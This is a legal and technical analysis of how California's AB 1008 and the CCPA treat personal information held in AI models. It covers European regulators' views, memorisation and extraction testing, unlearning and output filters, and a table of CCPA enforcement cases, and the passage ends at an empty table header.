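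Bauer-Kahan compared language models to zip files. A business could compress its customer records into a model, hand the model to a buyer and claim that it had sold no records, and she wanted the CCPA to apply as if it had sent a compressed spreadsheet. The June 2024 version of her bill therefore listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" as a format that personal information can take. The trade associations replied that weights are mathematical values from which nobody can retrieve anything identifiable, so businesses could not carry out access or deletion requests against them. Bauer-Kahan then replaced the weights with "systems". In a coalition letter, CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, still asked the governor to veto the bill and called the new wording "inaccurate and misleading".

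CalPrivacy's board voted to support the bill, as Mahoney (2024), the agency's deputy director for policy, had recommended in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*. She argued that the bill restated existing law because information does not stop being personal when it enters an AI system, so businesses already had to limit their use of it there and answer requests to see, correct or delete it. She cited Indiana University researchers who found that ChatGPT could output the email addresses of New York Times reporters. She also expected the clause to work alongside draft rules on opting out of training and on risk assessments for language models, both of which CalPrivacy later dropped.

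### What the clause leaves open

Francis and colleagues point out that the Act does not define "systems". The word could mean the trained model alone or the whole product, including software that checks each reply before anyone sees it. If the support company's model can recite a customer's phone number but a filter always catches it, the model is capable of outputting the number but the product is not.

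The legislative record favours looking at the product. Francis and colleagues describe a floor analysis that Assembly staff wrote on 31 August 2024, which suggested four ways to comply with a deletion request:

- filtering the system's inputs and outputs
- leaving the person's information out of the training data
- fine-tuning the model so that it does not output the information
- changing the model's parameters directly

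A business that chose the filter would leave the model's weights unchanged. But a floor analysis is only evidence of what legislators meant. The regulations require a business to erase, deidentify or aggregate the information, and a filter does none of these.

The Act also does not explain how to show that a system is "capable" of outputting personal information. On the widest reading, every chatbot is, because it can repeat a phone number that a user has just typed. On the narrowest reading, only information that turns up in ordinary use counts. A workable test would be whether the information comes from the training data, rather than from the prompt or a lucky guess, and whether someone could obtain it with reasonable effort. The Act already uses a similar standard in its definition of personal information, which depends on what someone could "reasonably" link to a consumer.

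The clause also refers to personal information in general, without mentioning the person who makes the request. A system that can output one customer's address plainly meets the description, but it would be odd to conclude that it contains the details of every other customer in its training data. It makes more sense to ask separately for each person whether the system contains their information.

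If a model contains personal information, selling the model means selling that information, as Bauer-Kahan intended. Francis and colleagues note that buying or licensing such a model would carry the same duties as buying a large database. The support company would have to offer customers an opt-out before it sold a general writing model. If a customer whose number the model repeats opted out, the company could honour the opt-out only by changing the model.

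### How European regulators disagree

European regulators have debated the same question under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which does not mention models either. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, makes the fullest case that models contain no personal data. Before training, software cuts text into fragments called tokens, so that the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model then learns numbers that describe how such tokens tend to follow one another across all its training texts. The paper argues that a token does not point to any person, unlike the identifiers that the EU's highest court has treated as personal data, such as vehicle identification numbers, which each point to a particular object and its owner.

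Hamburg's data protection authority concludes that storing a language model is not processing personal data, and that people's rights to access, correct or erase their data apply to the system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view five months later. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract their data from the model or obtain it through queries. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. The developer must support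 a claim of anonymity with documents and tests, and a model available only to a company's employees may need less testing than one open to the public.

Hamburg and the EDPB agree that the GDPR covers training and that people have rights over a system's output. They disagree about whether a model's weights can contain personal data. Hamburg holds that tokens and the relations between them have no link to an individual, so the answer "does not depend on the means available to a potential controller". The EDPB holds that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the relation, and that only evidence about a particular model can show whether it does.

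In Hamburg's view, a company that filters its model's outputs has done what the law requires, and a developer's unlawful training does not affect customers who use the model. The EDPB, by contrast, wants regulators to consider what someone with direct access to the model could extract, which an output filter does not prevent. If the model retains personal data, the EDPB also expects a company that deploys another company's model to check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

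The EDPB has the better argument. Computers also store text files as numbers, one for each letter, and no single number refers to a person. Hamburg replies that a file can be converted back into the original text, whereas no key restores a model's whole training set. This is true, but it does not address cases where a model reliably produces a particular person's phone number.

Hamburg also argues that extraction takes disproportionate effort. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2023 that an extraction had cost them $200, but Hamburg objected that this covered only 25 million queries, not the researchers' time and expertise or the work of comparing the answers with nine terabytes of text. The objection matters when an outsider tests somebody else's model, but it matters little for the support company, which already has the weights, the transcripts and engineers who can compare the two.

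The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position in between. It considers that a model contains only the few personal details it memorised because they occurred often in training, and that a prompt is needed to retrieve them. According to the IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the EDPB's opinion uses "may" or "might" 161 times, so national authorities will probably reach different results.

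Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) also sought views in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025). *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) summarises the 30 responses, more than half of them from business. Two-thirds of the responses favoured judging each model by its risks. The rest were split evenly between the view that language models are always anonymous and the view that they never are.

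None of this binds California. But AB 1008 focuses on what a system can output, which is much closer to the EDPB's approach than to Hamburg's. Whether a model must be changed or deleted therefore depends on the results of memorisation tests.

### What an extraction test measures

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with a language model and picked out the passages it had most likely memorised, some of which contained sensitive information. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from various models and showed that ChatGPT's safety training did not prevent extraction. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) recounts both results, along with later work by Carlini and colleagues, who found that models memorise more when they are larger, when a text appears more often in training and when the prompt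 supplies more context.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test for extraction. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and counts an extraction if the model continues with the other 50 word for word.

Some researchers instead calculate how likely the model is to produce the passage. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token in turn:

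*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, it will produce the whole continuation about 61% of the time. At 0.9 for each token, it will do so 0.5% of the time.

A model can produce a passage from its training data without having memorised it, because the passage may be easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compare each passage with similar passages that the model cannot have seen in training. Using a published extraction method, they got an older model, Llama 2 13B, to produce a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method also got it to produce a sentence that a basketball player spoke in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training ended. The method's success with the Gretzky line is therefore not evidence that the model memorised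 it.

In their test, *N* unseen passages serve as controls. If *k* of them score at least as high as the passage under test, the chance of a result that strong without memorisation is at most

(*k* + 1) / (*N* + 1)

The support company could use the evaluation chats that it keeps out of training as controls. It would need to leave out any chat whose phone number also appears in a training chat. If 300 controls contain a phone number, and the model gives a customer's number a higher probability than it gives any of those 300, the p-value is 1/301, or 0.33%. With about 140 requests a month from people whose chats are in the training set, the company should expect a false alarm about every two months.

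A passage that does not stand out in a test may still be in the model, since another prompt might bring it out. Cooper and colleagues state that such a result is not evidence against memorisation.

### What recent studies found

Three studies measured how often models correctly complete personal details when given the text that preceded those details in training. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) tested GPT-J, an open model from 2021. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested the open Pythia models on 483 hand-checked items. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested multilingual models in 32 languages.

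| Study | Largest model tested | Email addresses correct | Phone numbers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Private Memorization Editing* | GPT-J | 16% | 4.03% |
| Subramani and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 19.6% | 3.3%, or 4.9% with the prefix +1 |
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT3, 13 billion parameters | 1.08% | 0.23% |

Subramani and colleagues conclude that models repeat personal information "rampantly", while Luo and colleagues conclude that such leaks are rare. The phone number percentages from Subramani and colleagues work out to only two numbers out of 61 and four out of 81. Subramani and colleagues also did not check whether the prompts revealed the answers.

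Luo and colleagues measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt. For the phone numbers that the largest model got right, the overlap averaged 85%, compared with 18% for those it got wrong. Many prompts contained a fax number that differed from the phone number by only one or two digits. When they counted only cases with little overlap, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language.

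Luo and colleagues have the stronger evidence on how often models reproduce personal data, because they tested the largest model alone on roughly 50,000 phone numbers and controlled for hints. Even at the highest rates reported, a model fails to complete about 95% of phone numbers when given the exact text that preceded them. But a low average does not protect the few people whose details a model holds.

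The evidence from larger models is similarly mixed. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia passages. It completed 7.54% of the passages it had trained on with the correct ten tokens, compared with 1.84% of similar passages it had never seen. About 24% of the apparent memorisation was therefore predictable text.

Researchers found that Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, had memorised some 50-token passages from books to which it gave a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷, so low that nobody could run the model often enough to see them come out. They reserve the word "extractable" for text that a tester would almost certainly obtain in a realistic number of attempts. It would be better to read "capable" in the CCPA the same way, because otherwise a system would count as containing information that no one will ever get from it.

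*Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation, provides the evidence closest to the support company's project. Models trained on chat logs could infer facts about the people chatting, though with low accuracy. Testers who already knew more about a person could more easily obtain the remaining facts. Training on paraphrases sometimes made a model better at recalling the facts, so software that looks only for exact wording will miss part of what a model has learned.

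None of these studies fine-tuned a model on customer chats. Fine-tuning goes over a small dataset several times, and repetition increases memorisation, so the company cannot assume its own rate is as low as the one Luo and colleagues found.

### Five ways to respond

| Response | Effect on the weights | Cost to the support company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the chat | Replaces them | Hours or days per run | Leaves the vendor's original model alone |
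| Retrain one piece | Replaces some of them | Part of a run | Many requests together affect every piece |
| Approximate unlearning | Adjusts them | Less training, more testing | Information can remain or come back |
| Output filter | None | Small | Misses reworded details |
| Wait for the next model | Replaces them later | Almost none | The model can repeat details meanwhile |

Full retraining means training again from the start on data without the person's chats. The support company would discard its adjustments to the vendor's model and fine-tune again. If its 50,000 chats average 500 tokens and each run goes over them three times, a run processes 75 million tokens. Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Bortnikov and Gosten. That is 200,000 times as many, so a large developer will not retrain for one person.

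Retraining also removes only the personal data the company has found. The customer's number may appear in a chat her neighbour wrote, or in the vendor's original model if the number was once on a web page.

In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation than full retraining, called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated" training. The developer splits the data into pieces, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, for example by vote. Within each piece, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each one. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model for the piece containing that person's data, starting from the checkpoint before their slice. In the experiments, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records, but only 1.36 times as fast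 on a large image collection.

The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. With *S* pieces and *k* randomly placed requests, the expected number of pieces to retrain is

*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᵏ)

With 20 pieces, one request affects one piece, a week's 33 requests affect about 16, and a month's 140 affect nearly all of them. Voting also suits models that sort things into categories better than models that write, because twenty models would have to compute every reply. The support company can get much of the benefit by fine-tuning a separate version for each shop, which it might do anyway. A request from the woman in Fresno then affects only her shop's version.

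Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights instead. The simplest method reverses the training step, so each weight *w* becomes *w* + *ηg* rather than *w* − *ηg*. This makes the model less likely to produce the wording of the deleted chat. Further training on other chats is supposed to preserve the model's abilities.

Evaluations of unlearning methods have been discouraging. In *MUSE* (2024), Shi and colleagues tested eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters. Most reduced word-for-word repetition of the deleted texts, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. The researchers measured leakage by checking whether the model still behaved differently on the deleted texts than on texts it had never seen. The methods often damaged the models' general abilities and worked poorly when deletion requests arrived one after another, as they do at the support company.

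Zhang and colleagues reported in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that unlearning methods designed to protect a model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place. When they rounded the model's weights to save memory, as companies routinely do, the figure rose to 83%. Newer methods may do better, but a company that relies on one would have to test every version of the model it uses.

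Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), arguing that removing information from a model and keeping it out of the model's outputs are separate aims, and achieving one does not achieve the other. A model that never trained on someone's data may still infer the same facts from other data, while a model that never outputs the facts may still contain them. Deletion law calls for removal, but people who request deletion mostly want the information to stop appearing.

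This objection matters less for a phone number, which a model can't infer from the rest of its training data, than for an illness, which it could infer from a list of purchases. Luo and colleagues add that some methods for editing personal details out of models start from leaked details without checking whether the model memorised them.

An output filter compares each draft with a list of blocked details and withholds any match. It works from the day the company installs it and can handle phone numbers well if it first strips spaces and punctuation. It will miss a number written out in words unless its designers planned for that, and it can hardly block a fact such as "she has diabetes", which can be phrased in so many ways. In 2022 Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stopped a model from repeating any training text exactly, but near-copies still got through.

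Francis and colleagues point out that a filter must also keep the details it blocks. Storing scrambled codes instead of phone numbers helps only a little, because an American area code has about eight million possible numbers and a computer can try them all in seconds. The company should use a secret key to make the codes and store the key elsewhere.

In the German consultation, 76% of respondents still favoured acting on inputs and outputs, while 4% considered unlearning usable. Bortnikov and Gosten summarise filtering as treating the symptoms and as the only practical option at present. These are opinions from 30 organisations and individuals, not measurements.

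Waiting for the next model adds almost no burden if the company already retrains every four weeks, but it works only if the next run starts from the vendor's original model. If engineers continue from the current weights, whatever those weights hold carries over to the new version. The same can happen if they train on the assistant's old drafts, some of which may contain details the company deleted.

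### A phone number the model can repeat

Suppose an agent is helping a customer in Oregon with a lost parcel, and the assistant drafts a reply telling the customer to call a number in Fresno. The number belongs to the woman who wrote about her test strips, and she has asked the company to delete her data.

The company should test the model before erasing her chat, because the test uses the words that came before her number in it. If her number stands out from the controls, the engineers should run the same test on the vendor's original model. If the original model also produces the number, it probably came from the web, and fine-tuning again will not remove it. If she published the number herself, it may not be personal information under the Act. If only the fine-tuned model produces it, the chats are the source.

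The company can then add her number to the filter's list the same day. It should also search its stored drafts and customer logs for the number, since the Oregon customer's record now contains it. It should leave her chats, and any others that contain the number, out of the next training run. Once the new model has passed the same test, the company should delete the old weights and checkpoints.

She has a strong claim to have the model changed. The system can output information the company collected from her, which is personal information under AB 1008, and none of the exceptions to deletion fits. The company could cite the floor analysis to argue that a filter is enough. But fine-tuning takes it hours or days, so it would struggle to justify leaving the number in the weights, where a leak or a faulty filter could expose it.

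A developer of a very large model has a better case for filtering first and retraining later. Technology Law's *California legislature clarifies privacy obligations for AI models* (2024), written before the governor signed the bill, suggested suppressing a person's information in outputs and retraining every 90 days, but described this as feasible only for smaller, self-hosted models. The support company has such a model, and its four-week schedule would be faster than that. For one phone number, a regulator could probably expect no more of the largest developers than a filter followed by the next full model, although nobody has tested this.

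### A chat that left no detectable trace

A man in Redding who once asked when his desk lamp would arrive also requests deletion. The company runs the same test on the details in his chat, and the model gives them no higher probability than it gives similar details in the evaluation chats.

His chat changed the weights slightly. But the Act gives him rights over information, and a small influence on a model's style that nobody can connect with him is not information about him in any useful sense. The company should delete the chat, keep it out of the next training run and leave the current model in service. The Hamburg data protection authority would agree. The result would probably be the same under the EDPB's opinion, provided the company had tested the model properly, although under that opinion passing a test shows resistance only to the methods the test covers.

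He could object that a failed test proves nothing, as Cooper and colleagues accept. The CCPA does not settle who bears that uncertainty. It would be fair to require a test that a competent engineer would consider thorough, and to accept its result unless new evidence appears. The company should record the test's method, controls and date, which it can do without keeping his chat. It will replace the model within weeks in any case.

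A company that never tests its model for memorised personal details cannot credibly claim that it contains none. The EDPB considers that a developer fails its duty to show compliance if it cannot document its claim that a model is anonymous. California has no equivalent rule, but its regulator is unlikely to accept a lack of testing as proof that a model contains no personal details. The final orders that force companies to destroy whole models come from other laws and depend on how the company obtained its data, not on whether the model can reproduce it.

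### Requests to see or correct what a model says

If the Fresno woman asks what information the company holds about her, it can give her the transcripts, labels and logs, but not a list of what the weights contain. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, argues that a developer must first establish which facts about a person a model has learned, because a model with little information about someone may invent details. If the company asked the assistant about her and sent her the answer, she might receive a made-up account or facts about another customer with the same name.

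Engineers can use the matched comparison here too, by asking the model the same questions about a customer and about invented customers. If the answers about her are no better than those about the invented customers, she can't learn from them what the model contains. If the model gives her correct phone number and comparable numbers for nobody else, the company should tell her, because it now knows that its system holds her number.

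Correction raises a harder problem. Suppose the assistant keeps telling agents that a man in Chico has an unpaid bill, although he paid it in May. The statement relates to him even if it is false, and once a draft containing it is logged, the company holds an inaccurate record about him. If the mistake came from an old transcript in the assistant's searchable store, the company can fix it at once by correcting or removing the transcript. If it came from the weights, the company can give the assistant his current account status whenever he writes and leave the old chats out of the next training run. Filtering the assistant's output would work poorly, because the same mistake can be worded as "unpaid", "overdue" or "still owes".

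Under § 7001(m) of the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, the harm from refusing to correct information may outweigh the burden of correcting it if the person would foreseeably lose services or opportunities because of the refusal. If agents refuse the man in Chico a replacement because of the assistant's drafts, the company has to fix the problem, even if that means an extra training run. An error that appeared once in a thousand drafts, and that an agent deleted before sending the draft, would justify much less effort.

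Developers of large chatbots receive the same requests, but the person often has no account and the developer no record of them. Francis and colleagues mention that OpenAI offers a form for asking it to remove personal data from ChatGPT's outputs. Such a form can stop a false statement from appearing, but it does not correct it. To make a chatbot give a person's correct job title, the developer would have to change the model or connect it to a source that has the correct title, and the CCPA does not specify which.

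## What California's regulators have enforced so far

By 17 November 2026 the Attorney General and CalPrivacy had announced at least 18 cases under the CCPA, and none was based on training a model with personal information. Most concern advertising trackers and the links people use to opt out of them. Only the cases against Healthline and General Motors are based even partly on purpose limitation, the rule that determines whether the support company may train on its old chats. Both companies had passed data to outsiders, so the cases don't settle what a business may do with data it keeps.

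### What the cases are about

The table covers cases against businesses other than data brokers. The Attorney General's cases up to January 2026 appear in his office's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) and earlier announcements. CalPrivacy's orders up to August 2026 appear in its *Board decisions*.

| Announced | Company | Enforcer | Alleged conduct | Penalty | Rule |
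|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2022 | Sephora | Attorney General | Hid sales of data, ignored opt-out signals | $1.2 million | Notice, opt-out |
| Feb 2024 | DoorDash | Attorney General | Sold customers' data without telling them | $375,000 | Notice, opt-out |
| June 2024 | Tilting Point | Attorney General | Shared children's data without parents' consent | $500,000 | Children's data |
| Mar 2025 | Honda | CalPrivacy | Asked too much of people making requests | $632,500 | Requests, contracts |
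| May 2025 | Todd Snyder | CalPrivacy | Broken opt-out, needless identity checks | $345,000 | Opt-out, minimisation |
| July 2025 | Healthline | Attorney General | Shared article titles that hinted at illness | $1.55 million | Purpose, opt-out, contracts |
| Sept 2025 | Tractor Supply | CalPrivacy | Did not tell job applicants their rights | $1.35 million | Notice, opt-out, contracts |
| Oct 2025 | Sling TV | Attorney General | Confusing opt-out | $530,000 | Opt-out, children's data |
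| Nov 2025 | Jam City | Attorney General | No opt-out in 21 game apps | $1.4 million | Opt-out, children's data |
| Feb 2026 | Disney | Attorney General | Opt-out did not reach all devices | $2.75 million | Opt-out |
| Mar 2026 | PlayOn | CalPrivacy | No proper opt-out from ad tracking | $1.1 million | Opt-out |
| Mar 2026 | Ford | CalPrivacy | Added needless steps to opt-outs | $375,703 | Opt-out |
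| May 2026 | General Motors | Attorney General | Sold drivers' data and kept it too long | $12.75 million | Purpose, minimisation, notice, opt-out |
| Oct 2026 | Lyft | Attorney General | No opt-out in the app | $1.8 million | Opt-out |
| Nov 2026 | FedEx | CalPrivacy | Denied selling data, ignored opt-out signals | $2.975 million | Notice, opt-out |
| Nov 2026 | Hertz | CalPrivacy | Ignored opt-out signals | $1.55 million | Opt-out |
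| Nov 2026 | Filson | CalPrivacy | Systemic failures in online sales of data | $217,987 | Sale and sharing |

The California Privacy Protection Agency's annual report lists Tractor Supply's fine as $1.2 million, but the agency's later announcements list it as $1.35 million. The penalties in the table total about $31 million, and General Motors owes two-fifths of that.

California's regulators have mostly enforced opt-out rights because they can test compliance from outside a company. A technologist can visit a website with an opt-out signal switched on and check whether the page still sends data to advertisers. Apps are nearly as easy to check. Lyft's app gave people no way to refuse the sale of their information, according to *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

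Several other cases concern companies that demanded needless effort from consumers. Sling TV made customers who had already logged in enter their names, addresses and phone numbers in a form before it would stop selling their data. The support company must verify the identity of people who want their chats deleted, but it would risk the same complaint if it required the same checks for opting out.

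The DoorDash case is the most useful for companies that trade training data. DoorDash had joined a marketing cooperative, in which businesses pool customer records so that each can advertise to the others' customers. The Attorney General treated this as a sale although DoorDash received no money for the records. The same reasoning would probably apply to two support-software companies that swapped transcripts.

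Selling only to other businesses gives a company little protection from enforcement. FedEx claimed not to sell or share personal information while taking part in advertising that tracks people across websites, according to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026). The agency's executive director, Tom Kemp, said the decision confirmed that the Act also covers online surveillance in business-to-business settings. The support company sells to shops, but the people who type into its chat windows are consumers under the Act.

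CalPrivacy's order against Filson, a clothing retailer, introduced a remedy that could matter more to a model developer than a fine. Filson has 30 days to stop selling Californians' device data to advertising companies or sharing it with them, and may resume only when it can certify that it complies, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). The agency set a low fine because Filson had shown that it could not pay millions. If CalPrivacy decided that a company was training models unlawfully, it could seek a similar order to halt training until the company had audited its data.

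The agency has also brought 17 actions against data brokers, mainly over registration. A Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. That equals 182 days at the statutory $200 a day. In August 2026 the agency brought its first case against a broker under both the Delete Act and the CCPA. The agency alleged that the broker, LocateSmarter of Iowa, failed to register and demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out, according to Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*.

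### Healthline

Healthline publishes articles about illness and earns money from advertising, some of it targeted at individual readers. Dozens of trackers on its pages sent advertisers data that could identify a reader, along with the title of the article the reader had open. One title was "You've Been Newly Diagnosed with MS. What's Next?", so anyone who saw it with the identifying data could guess that the reader had multiple sclerosis.

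In July 2025 the Attorney General accused Healthline of ignoring opt-outs, violating the purpose limitation rule, lacking the required contracts and misleading readers with a consent banner that did not disable trackers. Healthline paid $1.55 million, then the largest CCPA settlement, without admitting wrongdoing, according to Steptoe's *Four Takeaways for CCPA-Covered Businesses from the Healthline Settlement*.

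The purpose claim is the most relevant to training. In the complaint, quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, the Attorney General argues that invisibly sharing intimate data may be unlawful even if a privacy policy briefly mentions it. Even a detailed disclosure, he adds, may not justify a use that differs substantially from what people reasonably expect. IAPP points out that this reading comes from the regulations, which list five factors for judging expectations, and not from the statute itself.

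Under the same argument, a company could not justify training on personal data merely by editing its privacy policy. The Fresno woman's chat about test strips is as intimate as an article title, and she would see no more of a training run than Healthline's readers saw of the trackers. But Healthline's data went to outsiders who could act on it. The support company could answer that its training run discloses nothing to anyone, if it has tested the model for memorised details.

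The remedy was also narrow. Healthline must stop disclosing information that links a person to an article title suggesting a diagnosis, but it may still run targeted advertising if its opt-outs work. A similar settlement would probably require the support company to remove health chats from its training set but let it keep the others.

Healthline assumed, without checking, that its advertising partners had agreed to an industry framework containing the required privacy terms. A developer that sends chats to a labelling firm under a standard contract could make the same mistake.

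### General Motors

General Motors (GM) collected names, contact details, locations and driving behaviour through OnStar, a service that gives directions and can summon an ambulance after a crash. The California Attorney General alleged in *Consumers Must Be in the Driver's Seat* (2026) that GM sold data about hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers, LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk Analytics, from 2020 to 2024. GM reportedly made about $20 million from such sales nationwide. The brokers wanted to develop a product that rates drivers for car insurers. At the time, GM's privacy policy stated that it did not sell driving or location data.

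The purpose claim was that drivers had given their data to get directions or help, not to inform insurers. According to DLA Piper's *California's GM Settlement* (2026), the minimisation claim was that GM kept data long after it had served drivers' needs and sent LexisNexis locations that were more precise than the rating product required. GM had been collecting data since 2016, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Unpacking California's Record CCPA Settlement with GM Over Connected Vehicle Data Sales* (2026), so some of it may have been years old when GM sold it.

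GM agreed to the following terms, subject to a court's approval:

- pay $12.75 million
- sell no driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years
- delete the driving data it holds within 180 days, except for limited internal uses, unless drivers expressly consent to its keeping the data
- ask LexisNexis and Verisk to delete what they bought
- assess the privacy risks of OnStar and report the results to the regulators

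It did not admit liability, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, which joined the case with three other counties.

Attorney General Rob Bonta summed up the lesson by saying that "companies can't just hold on to data and use it later for another purpose." His description closely fits the support company's plan. Taken literally, the remark would rule out any new use of old data, but the Act allows compatible purposes. The company's best protection is to delete chats on a schedule that it can justify without mentioning future models.

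A claim much like the one about precise locations could apply to training. The labelling firm needs to see what a customer asked and how the agent replied, but not the customer's phone number, so the company should mask the number before sending the chats. A contract permitting the transfer would not resolve this, because the firm would still receive more detail than it needs.

The case also shows that regulators can penalize a company even when consumers lose no money. California bars insurers from using driving data to set prices, so Californian drivers did not pay higher premiums, but GM still received the largest penalty in the Act's history. A regulator could therefore act against unlawful training even if the model had never leaked any data.

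The announced terms require GM to ask the brokers to delete the records, but they do not mention the driver-rating product or anything else built from the data.

In October 2026 GM agreed to a separate $220 million settlement with a group of states led by Oregon. GM must get drivers' clear permission before it collects or shares their driving and location data, according to *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (Nguyen, 2026).

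CalPrivacy fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder in 2025, partly for breaching the data minimisation principle with a form that asked people for more information than their privacy requests needed. California's later settlement with GM was the Attorney General's first data minimisation case, although the office promoted it as the first overall. It was the first to apply the principle to what a company does with data in its ordinary business, so it bears on training more than the Todd Snyder case does.

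DLA Piper advises against reading too much into one settlement. GM's privacy policy denied sales that GM was making, so the office could have won on deception alone, and nobody has tested the minimisation claim on less clear facts. The firm suggests watching whether the next two or three cases make minimisation a leading claim. The later cases against Lyft, FedEx and Hertz are all about opt-outs and notices.

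### Surveillance pricing

On 27 January 2026 the Attorney General opened an inquiry into surveillance pricing, which uses a person's data to decide what price to show them. His office sent letters asking large retailers, grocers and hotel companies what data they use to set prices, what they tell customers and what pricing experiments they have run. The announcement cites purpose limitation as the rule that such pricing may break.

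Consumer Reports found grocery prices on Instacart, a delivery service, that differed by as much as 23% from one customer to the next. Instacart later said it had stopped offering stores the technology behind the differences.

This inquiry is closer to training than either settlement because a shop can set personal prices without passing data to anyone else. To bring a case, the Attorney General would have to argue that a company broke the purpose rule by how it used its own customers' data internally. The same argument could apply to a shop that trained a pricing model on years of shopping records, since training puts the old records to a new use.

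The argument would be weaker against the reply assistant, because a customer may not mind learning that her chat helped an agent answer faster, whereas she would have an obvious grievance if she learned that her shopping history had raised her price. None of the five factors is directly about harm to the customer, but people are less likely to expect a use that works against them, and the necessity test does cover possible harm.

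### Whether any case has concerned training

As of 5 December 2026, neither of the two offices discussed here has publicly accused a business under the CCPA of training a model on personal information without a valid purpose, notice or consent. No decision requires a business to change or delete a model after a deletion request. The GM case comes closest, because the buyers wanted the data to develop a product that scores people.

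That result covers only what the offices have published. CalPrivacy reported hundreds of open investigations at the end of 2025 and does not name the companies. A company that changes its practices after a warning letter may never appear in an announcement, and either office can drop an inquiry without announcing it. Some of these unpublished inquiries may concern training.

In November 2026, in a dispute outside the CCPA cases, Bonta joined 42 attorneys general in opposing a plan by Character.AI, a service whose users chat with invented characters, to auction its platform and its users' private chats on 1 December. The sale would include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

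Chats like these would be attractive training data. The CCPA generally does not treat handing over personal information in the transfer of a business as a sale, so users could not opt out. But the buyer would have to notify users before using the chats in a way materially inconsistent with the original company's promises, and the purpose test would still apply to any training.

### Why there are so few cases to learn from

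The purpose rule took its present form only in 2023, and a court delayed enforcement of the regulations that explain it until an appeals court reversed the delay in February 2024. Investigations can also take years. CalPrivacy began questioning GM and other carmakers in 2023, and the GM settlement came three years later. An inquiry into training that began in 2024 might only now be nearing a result.

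Regulators also have difficulty detecting when companies train models on personal data. Even when CalPrivacy asked GM directly how it used and disclosed driving data, GM's answer left out the sales to LexisNexis and Verisk, according to *Takeaways from California's Record $12.75 Million GM Privacy Settlement*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The agency reopened the matter only after the New York Times reported on the sales in March 2024. The firm notes that the GM staff who answered may not have known about the sales.

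GM's sales left contracts and payments with two outside companies, but a training run on a company's own servers may leave only files and logs that its engineers control. An outsider has little reason to complain unless an employee speaks up or the model outputs somebody's personal details.

The cases in the table ended in settlements, which bind only the companies that signed them. Healthline and GM had strong reasons to settle, since a trial would have cost money and kept their conduct in the news. Because they settled, no judge has decided whether the Attorney General reads the purpose rule correctly. A company defending its training on customers' data could still argue that the regulations go beyond the statute, and a regulator would have no precedent to cite in response.

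CalPrivacy's small staff limits the cases it can attempt. In 2025 the same staff also handled rulemaking, data broker registration and public education. The agency had received more than 10,000 complaints since 2023, and the number was more than doubling each year. To show that a company used data for a purpose people didn't expect, the agency needs evidence of what thousands of people expected when they handed over their data. Proving that an opt-out link is broken takes little more than a screen recording, so an agency with limited staff will usually bring that kind of case.

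### What a violation could cost

The Act allows a fine of up to $2,663 for each violation, or up to $7,988 if the violation is intentional or involves someone the business knows is under 16. Both maximums are due to change in January 2027. The Attorney General usually adds a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which has its own penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

The Act does not define how to count violations, and almost everything depends on it. Suppose the support company fine-tunes its assistant every four weeks for a year, and a regulator decides that the training was incompatible with the purpose of the chats. A random set of 50,000 chats would involve about 47,000 Californians. At the basic rate, the largest possible fines are:

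| What counts as one violation | Training on 50,000 chats | Training on all 12 million |
|---|---|---|
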